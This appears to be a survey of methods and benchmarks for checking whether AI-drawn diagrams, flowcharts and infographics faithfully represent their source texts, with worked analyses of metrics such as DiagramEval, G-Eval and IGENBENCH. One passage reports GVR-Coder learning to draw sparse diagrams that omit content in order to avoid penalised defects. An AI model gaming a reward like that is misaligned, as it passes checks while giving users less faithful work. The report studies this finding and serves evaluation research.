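Suppose a hospital recommends building a new ward mainly for patient safety, partly to save money and, "as a minor benefit", to free up parking spaces. This gives three ranked pairs: safety over money, safety over parking and money over parking. In the diagram, money comes first, safety second and parking last, in both box size and order. Money and parking connect directly to the recommendation, but the model has put safety under the heading "Effects on patients", one step further away.

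| Feature | Pairs kept | Pairs reversed | Tied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Level | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.67 |
| Order | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The three scores should stay separate, because a good result for one feature could hide a bad one for another. Researchers don't yet know which feature affects readers of argument maps most, and a comprehension test could help settle this. The checker should record the size of each box as it appears on the page, because that is what readers see, even though drawing programs often enlarge a box just to fit a longer sentence.

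The check works only where the author ranks the reasons. If the hospital had listed safety, money and parking without ranking them, there would be no pairs to score. The diagram could still mislead readers by making one of the three much larger than the others, so the checker should separately record any strong emphasis that has no basis in the text.

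## Figures for research papers compared with the authors' own

Research papers often include a figure showing how their method works, which a checker can use as a reference diagram. In a paper on recognising faces, it might show a photo going into a program that finds faces and then into another that names them. Liang and You collected 361 such figures from papers accepted at CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, to test their scoring method, DiagramEval. They picked recent papers so that the models wouldn't have seen the figures in training.

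Each model had to draw the figure as SVG from the paper's text and the figure's caption. Liang and You also list a third input, a description of the authors' layout written by another model that had seen the original figure. That model had instructions to describe how the components connect, so its description may have revealed some of the arrows.

### From a drawing to a graph

DiagramEval starts by collecting the text in the SVG file. It treats two pieces of text as one node if their vertical positions differ by less than 1.5 times the font size and they overlap enough horizontally, which keeps two-line labels together. A small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, then corrects the list using the picture. It merges fragments, adds icons that stand for something, and removes text that contains only numbers or that explains, describes or gives an example. This is sensible for a method figure, but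 if the authors' figure had a note saying "tested on adults only", the model might remove it as an explanation, and a generated figure would not score lower for leaving it out.

The same model then gets the picture and the list of nodes, and outputs every pair of nodes joined by an arrow, with the arrow's direction. Under its instructions, every element should have at least one connection, so if a box in the figure connects to nothing, the model may report an arrow that isn't there.

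DiagramEval does all this for both the generated figure and the authors' own, then matches nodes with similar text and calculates node precision, recall and F1 from the matches.

To compare the arrows, DiagramEval discards every unmatched node along with its arrows. For each ordered pair of remaining nodes, it checks whether one can get from the first to the second by following arrows, in one step or several. Let $P_{gen}$ be the set of pairs for which this works in the generated figure, and $P_{ref}$ the same set for the authors' figure. Then

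$$\text{path precision} = \frac{|P_{gen} \cap P_{ref}|}{|P_{gen}|}, \qquad \text{path recall} = \frac{|P_{gen} \cap P_{ref}|}{|P_{ref}|}.$$

Liang and You compare paths instead of single arrows because generated figures often skip a minor step. They consider it normal for a model to draw a → c where the paper's own figure has a → b → c, if b doesn't matter much, and they criticise an earlier method, VPEval, for giving no credit for such shortcuts.

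### Testing the formula on small graphs

The printed formula gives no credit for them either. The model didn't draw b, so DiagramEval finds no match for it and removes it from the authors' figure, along with both of the authors' arrows. That figure then has no path from a to c, so the model's correct shortcut counts as an invention. If the model had drawn a and c with no arrow, DiagramEval would have marked nothing wrong.

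An easy fix is to look for paths in the whole graphs before restricting the comparison to matched nodes. Liang and You's released code may already do this, but the formula is the same in the preprint and the published paper. The table compares the printed formula with the corrected one and with an ordinary F1 for direct arrows.

| Authors' figure | Generated figure | Path F1, as printed | Path F1, whole graphs | F1 for direct arrows |
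|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → b → c | a → c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a → b → c | a and c, no arrow | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| a → b → c | a → b → c, plus a → c | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| a → b → c | a → b, c → b | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| a → b → c → a | the same loop, every arrow reversed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a causes b | a contradicts b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the model has added a direct arrow from a to c beside an intact chain. Neither path score changes, because c was already reachable from a. For example, an author might write that training makes nurses more confident and that confident nurses make fewer mistakes. An extra arrow from "training" to "fewer mistakes" would mean that training also reduces mistakes in some other way, which the author never claimed.

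A reversed loop is a worse problem because a path score can't detect it. Every node in a loop can be reached from every other, whichever way the arrows run, so the score doesn't change if the model reverses them all. Method figures may not contain many loops, but causal loop diagrams consist mostly of them.

In the last row, none of the scores reflects the error, because they don't take the arrow labels into account. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026), which describes a test with 32 figure-drawing tasks, gives the scientific example "PTEN inhibits PIP3", where the figure has to show one molecule in the cell inhibiting another, not activating it. A figure with an ordinary arrow between the two could show the opposite of what the text says and still get full marks on DiagramEval.

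The printed formula also misses an invented connection that runs through an invented box. If the authors drew no connection between a and c, and the model draws a → x → c, DiagramEval removes x and both arrows before comparing paths. The model's diagram loses a little node precision for x but isn't penalized for connecting a to c. The whole-graph version would detect that connection.

Path scores also depend on where in a chain an arrow is missing. In a → b → c → d, there are six pairs where one node leads to another. Removing the middle arrow leaves two of those pairs, for an F1 of 0.50, while removing the last arrow leaves three, for an F1 of 0.67. Omitting the middle arrow therefore lowers the score more, even though that arrow may well be the less important one.

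### What three models scored

Liang and You tested three models from early 2025.

| Model | Nodes per figure | Node precision | Node recall | Node F1 | Path F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.7 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The models have nearly the same node F1 but drew very different figures. Multiplying the number of nodes by the precision suggests that about nine of Claude's boxes matched the authors', compared with eight of Gemini's and five of Llama's. Claude also drew about 22 boxes that the authors hadn't. Some of these may be inventions, and others may be details from the paper that the authors left out of their figure. DiagramEval can't separate the two because it compares the drawing with the authors' figure, not with the paper's text. The authors'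 figure is also only one of several that a competent person might have drawn.

The formula may partly explain the low path scores. If half of the authors' boxes have no match, about half of the two-step paths between matched boxes disappear from the reference before the comparison. Any model that kept those connections as direct links then loses marks for them. Current models would probably score higher on both measures, but the formula would still penalize them whenever they simplified.

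Errors in reading the arrows add to the uncertainty. Liang and You picked one extracted arrow at random from each figure and had two researchers check whether it was there. The arrow was present in 86 percent of the authors' figures and 90 percent of the generated ones. The 90 percent result covers only 300 figures because the program found no arrows in the other 61. If the errors are independent, a rate of 86 percent means that all three arrows of a three-step path in the reference would be genuine only about 63 percent of the time. The check also doesn't show how many arrows the program missed, because the researchers looked only at arrows it had found.

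Two researchers also compared 50 of Gemini's figures with the authors' and rated whether both "express the same logic", using 1 for good, 0.5 for fair and 0 for bad. The ratings averaged 0.33, and nearly half were 0. They had a correlation of 0.43 with node F1 and 0.41 with path F1. With only 50 figures, the true correlation with node F1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.63. Node and path scores are therefore somewhat related to human judgment, but too weakly to decide whether a particular figure is acceptable.

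Counting boxes predicts people's ratings of the logic about as well as comparing paths does, but the two scores measure fairly different things. Liang and You report a correlation of only 0.23 between them across all the figures. If that also holds for the 50 rated figures, the best weighted combination of the two would correlate at about 0.53 with the ratings, so it makes sense to report both.

### Why image similarity is a poor check

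Before DiagramEval, researchers mostly scored generated diagrams with CLIPScore. It uses a model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers and is trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists. CLIPScore measures how similar two such lists are. A checker can compare the generated figure with a description of the original or with the original picture. In Liang and You's test, CLIPScore's correlation with the human ratings was only 0.11 using the description and 0.08 using the picture.

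Some of their examples show why. One generated figure contained all the text in the description but had no clear flow between parts, and it got a perfect CLIPScore and a path F1 of 0. Another had a path F1 of 1 but a CLIPScore of 0.26 because its layout and icons differed from the original's. Liang and You chose these cases because the measures disagreed, so the cases don't show how common such disagreements are. They also found that removing every connection from a diagram lowers its CLIPScore, but that changing the layout from vertical to horizontal can reverse part of the drop. Yet papers on new drawing methods often report improvements of just 0.01.

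Newer evidence from *SVGFaith* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; a different Liang) supports this. The study used pairs of SVG icons and illustrations in which one picture matched a description and the other broke it in a single respect, as well as pairs of descriptions for a single picture. CLIP and three similar measures picked the right member of the pair at least 79 percent of the time when the difference was which object appeared, but at most 67 percent when it was position or which object had which colour. Guessing would give 50 percent. When choosing between two pictures, CLIP was right on position less than half the time. An argument map depends almost entirely on which box connects to which, so CLIPScore is likely to be even less useful for checking one.

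### Reading the arrows from the finished picture

DiagramEval needs an SVG file, but many figures now come from image models. *SciFlow-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that converts a picture into a graph. It finds the shapes and the text separately, combines them into nodes, and writes the arrows out in Mermaid. Zhang and colleagues apply it to both the authors' figure and the generated one for 500 papers from 2025, then compare the direct arrows. This comparison catches the reversed loop and the extra arrow in the table above, but it also penalises every harmless shortcut, a problem Liang and You wanted to avoid.

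The program identifies boxes well but is much less accurate with arrows. On 100 published figures, it scored an F1 of 0.91 for boxes and 0.71 for arrows when compared with human-corrected graphs. Annotators made those corrections by editing the program's own graphs, which probably inflated the scores somewhat. The F1 for arrows was 0.70 on images made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, where people drew the graphs used for comparison, and 0.89 on diagrams that Graphviz drew from code.

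Zhang and colleagues didn't correct the benchmark's reference graphs by hand. Because so many arrows are misread, anyone checking one diagram should ask for the code or a list of links if the tool can provide it, and otherwise read the arrows themselves.

### A judge that allows simplification

Another approach is to give a judge model the paper's text. In *PaperBanana*, Zhu, Meng and colleagues (2026) built a system of the same name that draws method figures, and tested it on 292 papers from NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference. Their judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the paper's method section, the caption, the authors' figure and the generated one. It decides which figure is more faithful, or rates both as good or both as bad.

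The judge's instructions encourage simplification, such as drawing a standard component as one block, and state that a simpler figure isn't necessarily less faithful. But everything in the figure must have a direct basis in the text. A figure fails at once if it invents a component or a connection, reverses the flow, skips an essential step, leaves out a necessary connection, goes beyond the caption's scope, or contains garbled text.

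Unlike the rules in *PaperBanana*, DiagramEval penalizes invented content no more heavily than omissions. Suppose the authors' figure has 20 boxes. One model draws ten of them correctly and adds nothing, for a node F1 of 0.67. Another draws 13 correctly and adds seven invented boxes, for an F1 of 0.65. Under *PaperBanana*'s rules, the judge could accept the first figure if it kept the essential steps, but should reject the second because of its invented boxes.

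A win over the authors' figure counts as 100, a tie as 50 and a loss as 0, so the authors' own figures get 50 by definition.

| System | Faithfulness | Conciseness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBanana with Nano Banana Pro | 45.8 | 80.7 | 60.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro alone | 43.0 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| PaperBanana with GPT-Image-1.5 | 16.0 | 65.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 alone | 4.5 | 37.5 | 11.5 |

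A faithfulness score of 45.8 doesn't show how many figures were faithful, even though it looks close to human level. A system could get that score by losing 8.4 percent of the comparisons and tying the rest, or by winning 45.8 percent and losing the rest. A tie can also mean both figures were bad. The score of 4.5 is easier to interpret, since the model must have lost at least 91 percent of its comparisons.

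The overall score is even less informative about faithfulness. A figure that ties on faithfulness and wins on readability wins overall, even if both figures misrepresent the paper. PaperBanana's large lead over Nano Banana Pro used alone comes mostly from clearer, tidier figures, since its gain in faithfulness was only 2.8 points. In a blind test on 50 papers, people preferred PaperBanana's figures 73 percent of the time and Nano Banana Pro's 7 percent of the time, but they were also choosing an overall winner.

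To check the judge, two researchers rated 50 generated figures by the same rules and settled their disagreements by discussion. On faithfulness, the judge's verdicts had a Kendall's tau of 0.43 with theirs. Kendall's tau measures how well two sets of ratings agree on the order of each pair of figures, and runs from −1 to 1. If there were no ties, 0.43 would mean that the judge and the researchers ordered roughly 70 percent of pairs the same way. Zhu and colleagues call this agreement strong by the usual rule of thumb. It is enough to distinguish a score of 4.5 from one of 45.8, but the difference between 43.0 and 45.8 could easily be noise.

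Apart from the general biases of model judges, using Gemini 3 Pro as the judge is a problem because PaperBanana also uses it to plan each figure and criticise the drafts. When Zhu and colleagues examined failed figures, they mostly found redundant arrows, arrows with the wrong start or end, and arrows pointing the wrong way. The model often missed these errors when criticising drafts, so it may well miss them when judging too. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding structural measures like DiagramEval in future. The two methods would complement each other, since a graph comparison can find a misplaced arrow and a judge that reads the text can assess whether it matters.

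### When simplifying becomes omission

*PaperBanana* also contains some of the best evidence that tidying a diagram makes it less faithful. The system first writes a description of the figure. A "stylist" step then revises the description to match the look of recent conference papers, and an image model draws it. Adding the stylist raised conciseness by 17.5 points but lowered faithfulness by 8.5, from 39.2 to 30.7, because it sometimes removed technical details. Three rounds of criticism and redrawing then raised faithfulness to 45.8. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the criticism without the stylist, which might have produced even more faithful figures.

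Models also restyled diagrams that people had drawn. The judge preferred the look of the new version in 56 percent of cases and the old one in 37 percent. This comparison covered only aesthetics, so anyone who restyles a diagram this way should check it against the source again.

Neither method defines which steps are essential. Consider two method figures, each with three boxes in a row:

- Photo → shrink photo → find faces
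- Patient records → remove names → public database

Suppose a model leaves out the middle box in both figures. The graphs are identical, so any graph-based score will be the same. The node F1 is 0.80, and the path F1 is 0 by the printed formula or 1 by the corrected one. But the first figure is a reasonable simplification, while the second appears to show a hospital publishing its patients' names. A judge following the *PaperBanana* rules should accept the first and reject the second, if it recognises that removing names is an essential step.

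A checker can make this decision more consistently by taking the omitted boxes one at a time. They can read the arrow that replaces each box as a sentence, such as "the patient records go into a public database", and ask whether someone who believed only that sentence would be wrong about anything important in the source text.

A diagram's purpose also affects what it can leave out. The caption of a method figure sets its scope, so a figure captioned as an overview can omit more than one captioned as a detailed view of a single step. A generated diagram of a report usually has no such caption, but the user's request can set the scope instead. If the user asked only for the author's main reasons, leaving out a minor reason isn't an error, but leaving out a condition on a main reason still is.

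Leaving out a middle step is riskier in an argument map than in a method figure. Suppose a manager argues that sales rose after a series of adverts, so the adverts worked, and the company should therefore double its advertising budget. If the model draws an arrow straight from "sales rose" to "double the budget", the map still connects the evidence to the conclusion but omits the claim that the adverts worked. A critic would attack that claim first, since sales may have risen for other reasons.

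The *PaperBanana* rules for conciseness would also work badly for argument maps. A figure fails on conciseness if its boxes contain full sentences or more than 15 words, unless they show example data. Boxes in an argument map normally contain full sentences, because a claim needs a verb and often a caveat. For example, "Most commuters in one district had no alternative to driving last winter" would fail, while "No alternative to driving" would pass.

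## Flowcharts of teaching texts, graded by people and by models

When OpenAI's o3 drew diagrams of 25 teaching texts from a plain instruction, experts rated 19 of the diagrams as high quality. They also found that 15 of the 25 added something to the text or left something out, so at least nine diagrams were rated high quality but were unfaithful to the text.

These diagrams come from the study by Logacheva and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland, who had models write DOT code. The researchers wanted to know whether a good example in the prompt would make the diagrams more faithful.

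### Three ways of asking for a diagram

The first prompt contains only the source text and some advice on layout. The second adds an example, pairing another teaching text with a diagram that the researchers drew by hand. The third replaces both texts with discourse analyses of them. The model writes the analysis of the source text in an earlier step and uses it to pick the most similar of four examples.

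The analysis follows rhetorical structure theory, which describes how the parts of a text relate to each other. The model names the relations between clauses and joins neighbouring clauses into larger groups, usually marking one part as central and the other as secondary. One example text explains that several parts of a program can safely use a shared variable at the same time if none of them changes it. The analysis lists the "if" clause as a separate entry, labelled as a condition. A diagram without this clause would teach students that shared variables are always safe, and the separate entry probably makes the clause harder to lose.

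The theory suits explanations better than long arguments. Each clause or group of clauses has only one parent, so the analysis can't record a reason that supports two claims. It can join only adjacent clauses or groups, so it can't directly link a caveat on the last page to the claim it limits on the first page. The instructions also state that a text's final sentence is its central statement, although many authors put their main point first. In one of the sample analyses, o3 didn't follow this instruction and put the third of 12 clauses at the centre.

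### What the experts found

GPT-4o and o3 each diagrammed all 25 texts with all three prompts, for a total of 150 diagrams. Each row of the table covers 25 diagrams, so one diagram accounts for four percentage points.

| Model | Prompt | Added or omitted content | Factual error | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain instruction | 68% | 20% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | Text and diagram | 52% | 20% | 60% |
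| GPT-4o | Analysis and diagram | 48% | 4% | 40% |
| o3 | Plain instruction | 60% | 12% | 76% |
| o3 | Text and diagram | 36% | 4% | 84% |
| o3 | Analysis and diagram | 28% | 4% | 80% |

Across the two models, the share of unfaithful diagrams fell from 64 percent with the plain instruction to 38 percent with the analysis. Logacheva and colleagues describe this as a cut of nearly 70 percent in the odds, which is correct but sounds larger than the drop in the share. The text example reduced the share to 44 percent, but whether that effect is statistically clear depends on the assumptions behind the calculation.

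Quality, which covers logical flow, clear language, flowchart conventions, connections and layout, did not improve in the same way. The experts rated 70 percent of the plain-instruction diagrams as high quality and 60 percent of those based on an analysis, a difference that could be chance. The whole drop came from GPT-4o, whose diagrams became more faithful but less well made, while o3's share of high-quality diagrams rose slightly.

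One addition or omission was enough to mark a whole diagram as unfaithful, so the table doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as a missing safety condition, from minor ones, such as a missing example.

Two raters graded the quality of each diagram, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.83 for logical organisation, 0.68 for connections and 0.60 for layout. There is no agreement figure for faithfulness because all four experts discussed each case together. An earlier version of the paper, *Can We Improve Educational Diagram Generation with In-Context Examples?*, describes a first attempt in which students and experts filled in a survey without shared criteria. They agreed so little that the researchers couldn't use the results. That version also reports more errors on more complex texts. Most of the texts were short explanations of programming and similar subjects, so diagrams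 of research reports may contain more errors.

Each model also revised its own diagrams, using the picture, the code, and instructions to look for layout problems such as overlapping boxes. GPT-4o left layout problems unfixed or added new ones in 72 to 84 percent of diagrams, and o3 did so in about half. The revision prompt didn't include the source text, so neither model could have restored a missing condition except by luck.

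### Faithful to the analysis

For the third prompt, the experts compared each diagram with the analysis, not the original text, so a diagram that copied a mistake from the analysis still counted as faithful.

One of the sample analyses shows how this could matter. The text recommends a "good enough" algorithm for picking random numbers, then uses the words "For example" to introduce one based on the digits of π. The analysis leaves out "For example", so using the digits of π looks like the recommended method instead of one possibility among many. A diagram that repeated this error would match the analysis perfectly but misrepresent the text.

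Such mistakes were common. A linguist found at least one departure from the instructions in all of GPT-4o's analyses and 64 percent of o3's. Among the diagrams based on an analysis, 52 percent of GPT-4o's and 24 percent of o3's contained an error carried over from an earlier step. Some of these errors may concern only how two clauses relate, which wouldn't count as adding or omitting content. But if they all counted, and none were in diagrams already marked unfaithful, the share of unfaithful diagrams would rise from 48 to 100 percent for GPT-4o and from 28 to 52 percent for o3. With the plain instruction, the share was 68 percent for GPT-4o and 60 percent for o3. So o3 improved even in this worst case, though only slightly, while GPT-4o may not have improved at all.

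### A metric that gave almost everything full marks

Logacheva and colleagues later generated 600 more diagrams with newer models than GPT-4o and o3. They used the same 25 texts and three prompts with eight set-ups: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and three versions of GPT-5.6, each run both with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. GPT-5.4, rather than people, graded these diagrams for faithfulness, using two metrics from DeepEval, a software package for testing language models.

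The first metric has the judge list all the claims in the output and then check each one against the source:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{truthful claims}}{\text{all claims in the output}}.$$

DeepEval's guide to its metric, *Faithfulness*, defines a claim as truthful if it doesn't contradict the source. This is a very low bar, since most invented claims don't contradict anything. An answer further down the page says that claims need support from the source, but that doesn't fit the definition or the default settings. *Faithfulness Metric*, the guide to an independent version of the software called DeepEvalEx, says explicitly that a claim the source never mentions counts as faithful. Ragas, a rival package, is stricter. Its *Faithfulness* counts a claim only if a reader can infer it from the source.

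The bad diagram of the road charge made three claims: most commuters in one district must drive, the charge would hurt the poorest most, and road charges reduce traffic. The author offers another explanation for the fall in traffic but never denies that the charge reduced it. DeepEval's rule would therefore probably accept all three claims, for a score of 1. Ragas' rule should reject the third claim, for a score of 0.67. Neither score would change if the diagram included the objection and the reply that it left out, because both metrics resemble precision without recall and check only what is in the output.

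In the study, every combination of model and prompt averaged between 0.96 and 1.00. Twenty-four perfect scores and a single zero would average 0.96. The metric couldn't distinguish the three prompts, so Logacheva and colleagues consider its results uncertain. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that nearly all the diagrams were faithful.

### How G-Eval works

The second metric, G-Eval, produces an overall grade. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) give a model a task and a criterion, such as whether a summary is consistent with an article. The model first writes a list of steps for applying the criterion. It then receives these steps with the article and summary, and fills in a form with a grade from 1 to 5.

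Models nearly always give whole numbers, which produces many ties. G-Eval therefore uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible grade:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i.$$

If a model gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the score is 4.4. DeepEval reports the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

The user's instructions determine what G-Eval measures. DeepEval's guide, *G-Eval*, suggests steps such as penalising omitted details heavily, which the claim-counting metric can't do. A user could add a step that checks for lost conditions or reversed arrows. The guide recommends writing the steps out, because otherwise the model generates new ones on each run and the scores vary.

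On news summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, the best of the metrics tested. It also scored summaries by GPT-3.5 higher than summaries by professional writers, even when people preferred the writers' versions. All the diagrams here come from models, so this matters less, but it would matter in a comparison with diagrams drawn by people.

| Prompt | Average G-Eval score across the eight set-ups |
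|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.89–0.94 |
| Text and diagram | 0.92–0.95 |
| Analysis and diagram | 0.94–0.96 |

The differences were small but consistent, and the odds of a perfect score were about five times as high with the analysis as with the plain instruction. Neither a newer model nor more reasoning made a significant difference. The choice of text mattered more than the prompt, with averages for individual texts ranging from 0.84 to 0.99.

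The analysis again had an easier reference to match. GPT-5.6 Luna turned each analysis back into ordinary prose, and GPT-5.4 compared the diagram with that prose. The rewritten texts were very similar to the originals on average (BERTScore 0.94), but the least similar scored only 0.74. This could partly explain a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between prompts.

It may also come from copying. The analysis raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, from 0.40 to 0.75. The prompt was to turn the parts of the analysis into boxes, so the models evidently put whole clauses in the diagram. Copying a clause helps keep its conditions, but a flowchart that repeats most of the text doesn't save the reader much time.

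G-Eval ranked the three prompts in the same order as the experts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three prompts can be ordered only six ways. The experts graded diagrams by GPT-4o and o3, while G-Eval scored diagrams by other models. Nobody has shown that G-Eval gives low scores to the diagrams that people find unfaithful. Running it on the original 150 diagrams would be an easy way to test this.

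### One error or a share of errors

An average score of 0.93 and a failure rate of 60 percent may sound incompatible, but they can describe the same diagrams. Suppose a diagram makes 12 claims, and each has a 93 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 are right is

$$0.93^{12} \approx 0.42,$$

so 58 percent of such diagrams contain an error. With 24 claims, 82 percent would.

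Proportional and pass-or-fail scoring can both mislead. If a diagram has 20 links and reverses the one that leads to the conclusion, that error ruins the diagram, but its proportional score is still 0.95. Pass-or-fail scoring catches the error, but it also fails diagrams for trivial slips, and it puts long texts at a disadvantage because they offer more chances to make one. Reporting the number of errors along with the share of diagrams that contain a serious one would avoid most of these problems.

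Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GVR-Coder*, use pass-or-fail scoring with a more lenient rule. Their system of the same name draws SVG diagrams of office documents and meeting notes. To pass their factual check, a diagram has to meet three conditions:

- Every piece of text in it has a direct source in the document. Translations, group boxes, "End" boxes and accurate titles are exempt.
- It includes the main people or groups involved, the key steps and any stated outcome.
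- Its branches divide the material in a consistent way, and its type and connections match the document.

The second condition allows a diagram to omit minor details, whereas any omission could count against a diagram in the Aalto study. Designers who applied these conditions gave GVR-Coder 9.05 out of 10 for matching the text. Each rating was a pass or a fail, so about 90 percent of the ratings were passes. Gemini 3 Pro got 8.89 and GPT-5.5 got 8.26. Because the texts and the rules were both different, these figures don't show that the newer systems are far more faithful than o3.

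The conditions would need changes before they could be used on arguments. They don't cover hedges, limits or objections, so a box reading "Most commuters must drive" could pass even if the survey covered one district in one winter. The rule about consistent branches could also favor an unfaithful diagram. If an author sorts reasons into "costs", "winter" and "buses", a faithful diagram would have the same inconsistent headings and might fail.

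The paper's most impressive numbers measure visual quality and have little to do with faithfulness. GVR-Coder checks and repairs each drawing up to three times, which raised its acceptance rate from 67 to 96 percent. A diagram is accepted if it has no visible defects, such as overlapping boxes, cut-off text or badly drawn connectors. The prompt for the checking step lists six kinds of problem, but missing or invented content is not among them.

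Xu and colleagues first rewarded the model only for avoiding visible defects, and it learned to draw overly simple diagrams that left things out, since these have fewer places for defects. They fixed this by also rewarding it for using at least 80 percent as many shapes as a reference drawing. The added reward keeps diagrams from becoming too sparse, but it counts boxes with invented steps the same as those with real ones.

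### Can a model judge recognise a bad diagram?

Logacheva and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning set to high, grade diagram quality, and compared its grades with the experts'. The published figures are consistent with a test on the 150 diagrams that people had graded, 49 of which were low quality. The model flagged 23 diagrams as low quality and was right about 19 of them, but it missed the other 30 low-quality diagrams. Its precision was 0.83, its recall 0.39 and its F1 0.53.

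These verdicts concerned logic, connections and layout, so they don't show how well GPT-5.6 would detect unfaithful diagrams. Xu and colleagues tested this for their own judge, Gemini 3 Pro. Its factual verdicts on 200 diagrams had an F1 of 0.87 against human experts' verdicts.

The gap between 0.53 and 0.87 may be smaller than it looks. An F1 score depends on which verdict counts as a hit. The figure of 0.53 is for finding bad diagrams. For finding good ones, the same verdicts by GPT-5.6 give

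$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.76 \times 0.96}{0.76 + 0.96} \approx 0.85.$$

A judge that called every diagram good would have scored 0.80 by this measure. If the 0.87 is for diagrams that pass, it is equally hard to interpret, because a judge that passed everything would score 0.95 where nine in ten diagrams pass.

Other studies suggest that model judges do better on content than on appearance. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 experts rated 30 illustrated explanations. A model's ratings had a rank correlation of at least 0.80 with theirs on logical coherence and on whether the diagram fitted the problem, but only about 0.40 on layout. People easily noticed overlapping elements and misplaced labels that the model missed. Misplaced labels can also affect content, since putting a "not" or a "may" on the wrong arrow changes two claims. The experts also agreed poorly with each other about layout (an alpha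 of about 0.30), so no judge could have matched them closely.

In *ChartAnno* (2026), GPT-5.4's ratings of notes that models had added to charts had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, and repeating the test gave almost the same results. At the low end, Zhu and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.43 for the faithfulness of research figures. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because both measure how well two rankings agree, but Spearman usually comes out higher than Kendall's tau on the same data. Judging a research figure is probably also harder than judging a note on a chart, because it requires following many arrows through a long text.

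Researchers often check a model's grades by comparing them with those of other models. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 regrade the appearance of diagrams, and GVR-Coder still ranked first. This check was useful because Gemini 3 Pro, the original grader, had also drawn the training diagrams, set the rewards and checked the drafts. But if all the models miss the same misplaced label, their grades can still agree, so only a comparison with human grades can reveal the shared error.

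Such comparisons are still patchy. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a review of research on software diagrams, reports that most studies rely on experts to decide whether a diagram's meaning is correct, and that the studies are inconsistent in reporting how far those experts agree. A study that uses a model judge should at least report how many of the unfaithful diagrams the judge detected. This requires diagrams with known errors, which researchers can get by having people grade the diagrams or by planting the errors themselves.

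## Infographics checked question by question

An infographic drawn by an image model is a picture, with no code that lists its boxes and arrows. A program can try to reconstruct them, but much of an infographic consists of numbers, charts and icons, which don't form a graph. Another approach is to write yes-or-no questions about what the picture should show and then check the picture for the answers. *IGENBENCH* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was the first benchmark to test infographics this way.

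### From a prompt to a list of questions

Tang and colleagues collected about 42,000 real infographics from sources such as Statista and Visual Capitalist, and narrowed them down to 600, covering 30 types. A model described the layout of each one and copied out its data, and people corrected the results. The description and data form a prompt that an image model has to use to draw a new infographic.

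One prompt is for a bubble chart of the 15 most visited websites, with circles sized by number of visits. Google's Nano Banana Pro drew 16 circles and gave some of them the wrong colour. Few readers would count the circles, but asking whether there are exactly 15 would reveal the mistake.

A language model turns each sentence of the layout description into one question, such as whether a certain title appears at the top left. It then adds questions about three things that experts consider essential: whether every data item appears with no extras, whether the items are in the right order, and whether sizes and positions match the values. This produced 5,259 questions in ten categories, or nearly nine per infographic. A vision model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answers them from the image. Anything unclear or only partly right counts as a no.

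The questions check printed numbers less well. The model that writes them has instructions not to ask about each row of data, and its standard question about numbers covers only whether they contradict one another. An infographic with one wrong number could pass that question if nothing else in the picture conflicted with it.

### Right on most questions, wrong on half the infographics

Tang and colleagues tested ten image models. The report *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), on an open model of the same name, adds scores for several newer ones. The last column below shows how many infographics would be entirely correct if each had nine questions and errors were independent.

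| Model | Questions passed | Infographics entirely correct | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 90% | 49% | 39% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 88% | 38% | 32% |
| SenseNova-U1.5, with an expanded prompt | 76% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 74% | 13% | 7% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 73% | 17% | 6% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 61% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 55% | 12% | under 1% |

For Nano Banana Pro, the expected share is

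$$0.90^9 \approx 0.39.$$

To get 90 percent of infographics entirely right, a model with independent errors would have to pass almost 99 percent of the questions.

Every model did better than it would have if its errors were independent, so errors must cluster in certain infographics. Some prompts are harder than others. Tang and colleagues found that models did worse on longer prompts, mainly because these contained more data. Across the ten models, average accuracy was 53 percent for pie charts but 25 percent for bump charts, which show how rankings change over time.

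Even so, Nano Banana Pro's faulty infographics contain only about 1.8 errors on average. With nine questions and a 10 percent failure rate, the average across all infographics is 0.9 errors, but those errors all fall in the 51 percent of infographics that have any. Most of a faulty infographic is therefore right, which makes the errors easy to miss.

GPT-Image-1.5 passed fewer questions than Seedream 4.5 but got twice as many infographics entirely right. On 100 infographics published after the models came out, GPT-Image-1.5's accuracy per question fell from 52 to 29 percent, while most other models' scores hardly changed. Tang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark overlaps with the model's training data. If so, it could have reproduced the overlapping infographics well and done badly on the rest.

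The categories also differ in difficulty:

| Category | Average of ten models | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data items present, no extras | 21% | 84% | 89% |
| Sizes, colours and positions match the data | 26% | 86% | 61% |
| Order | 27% | 90% | 93% |
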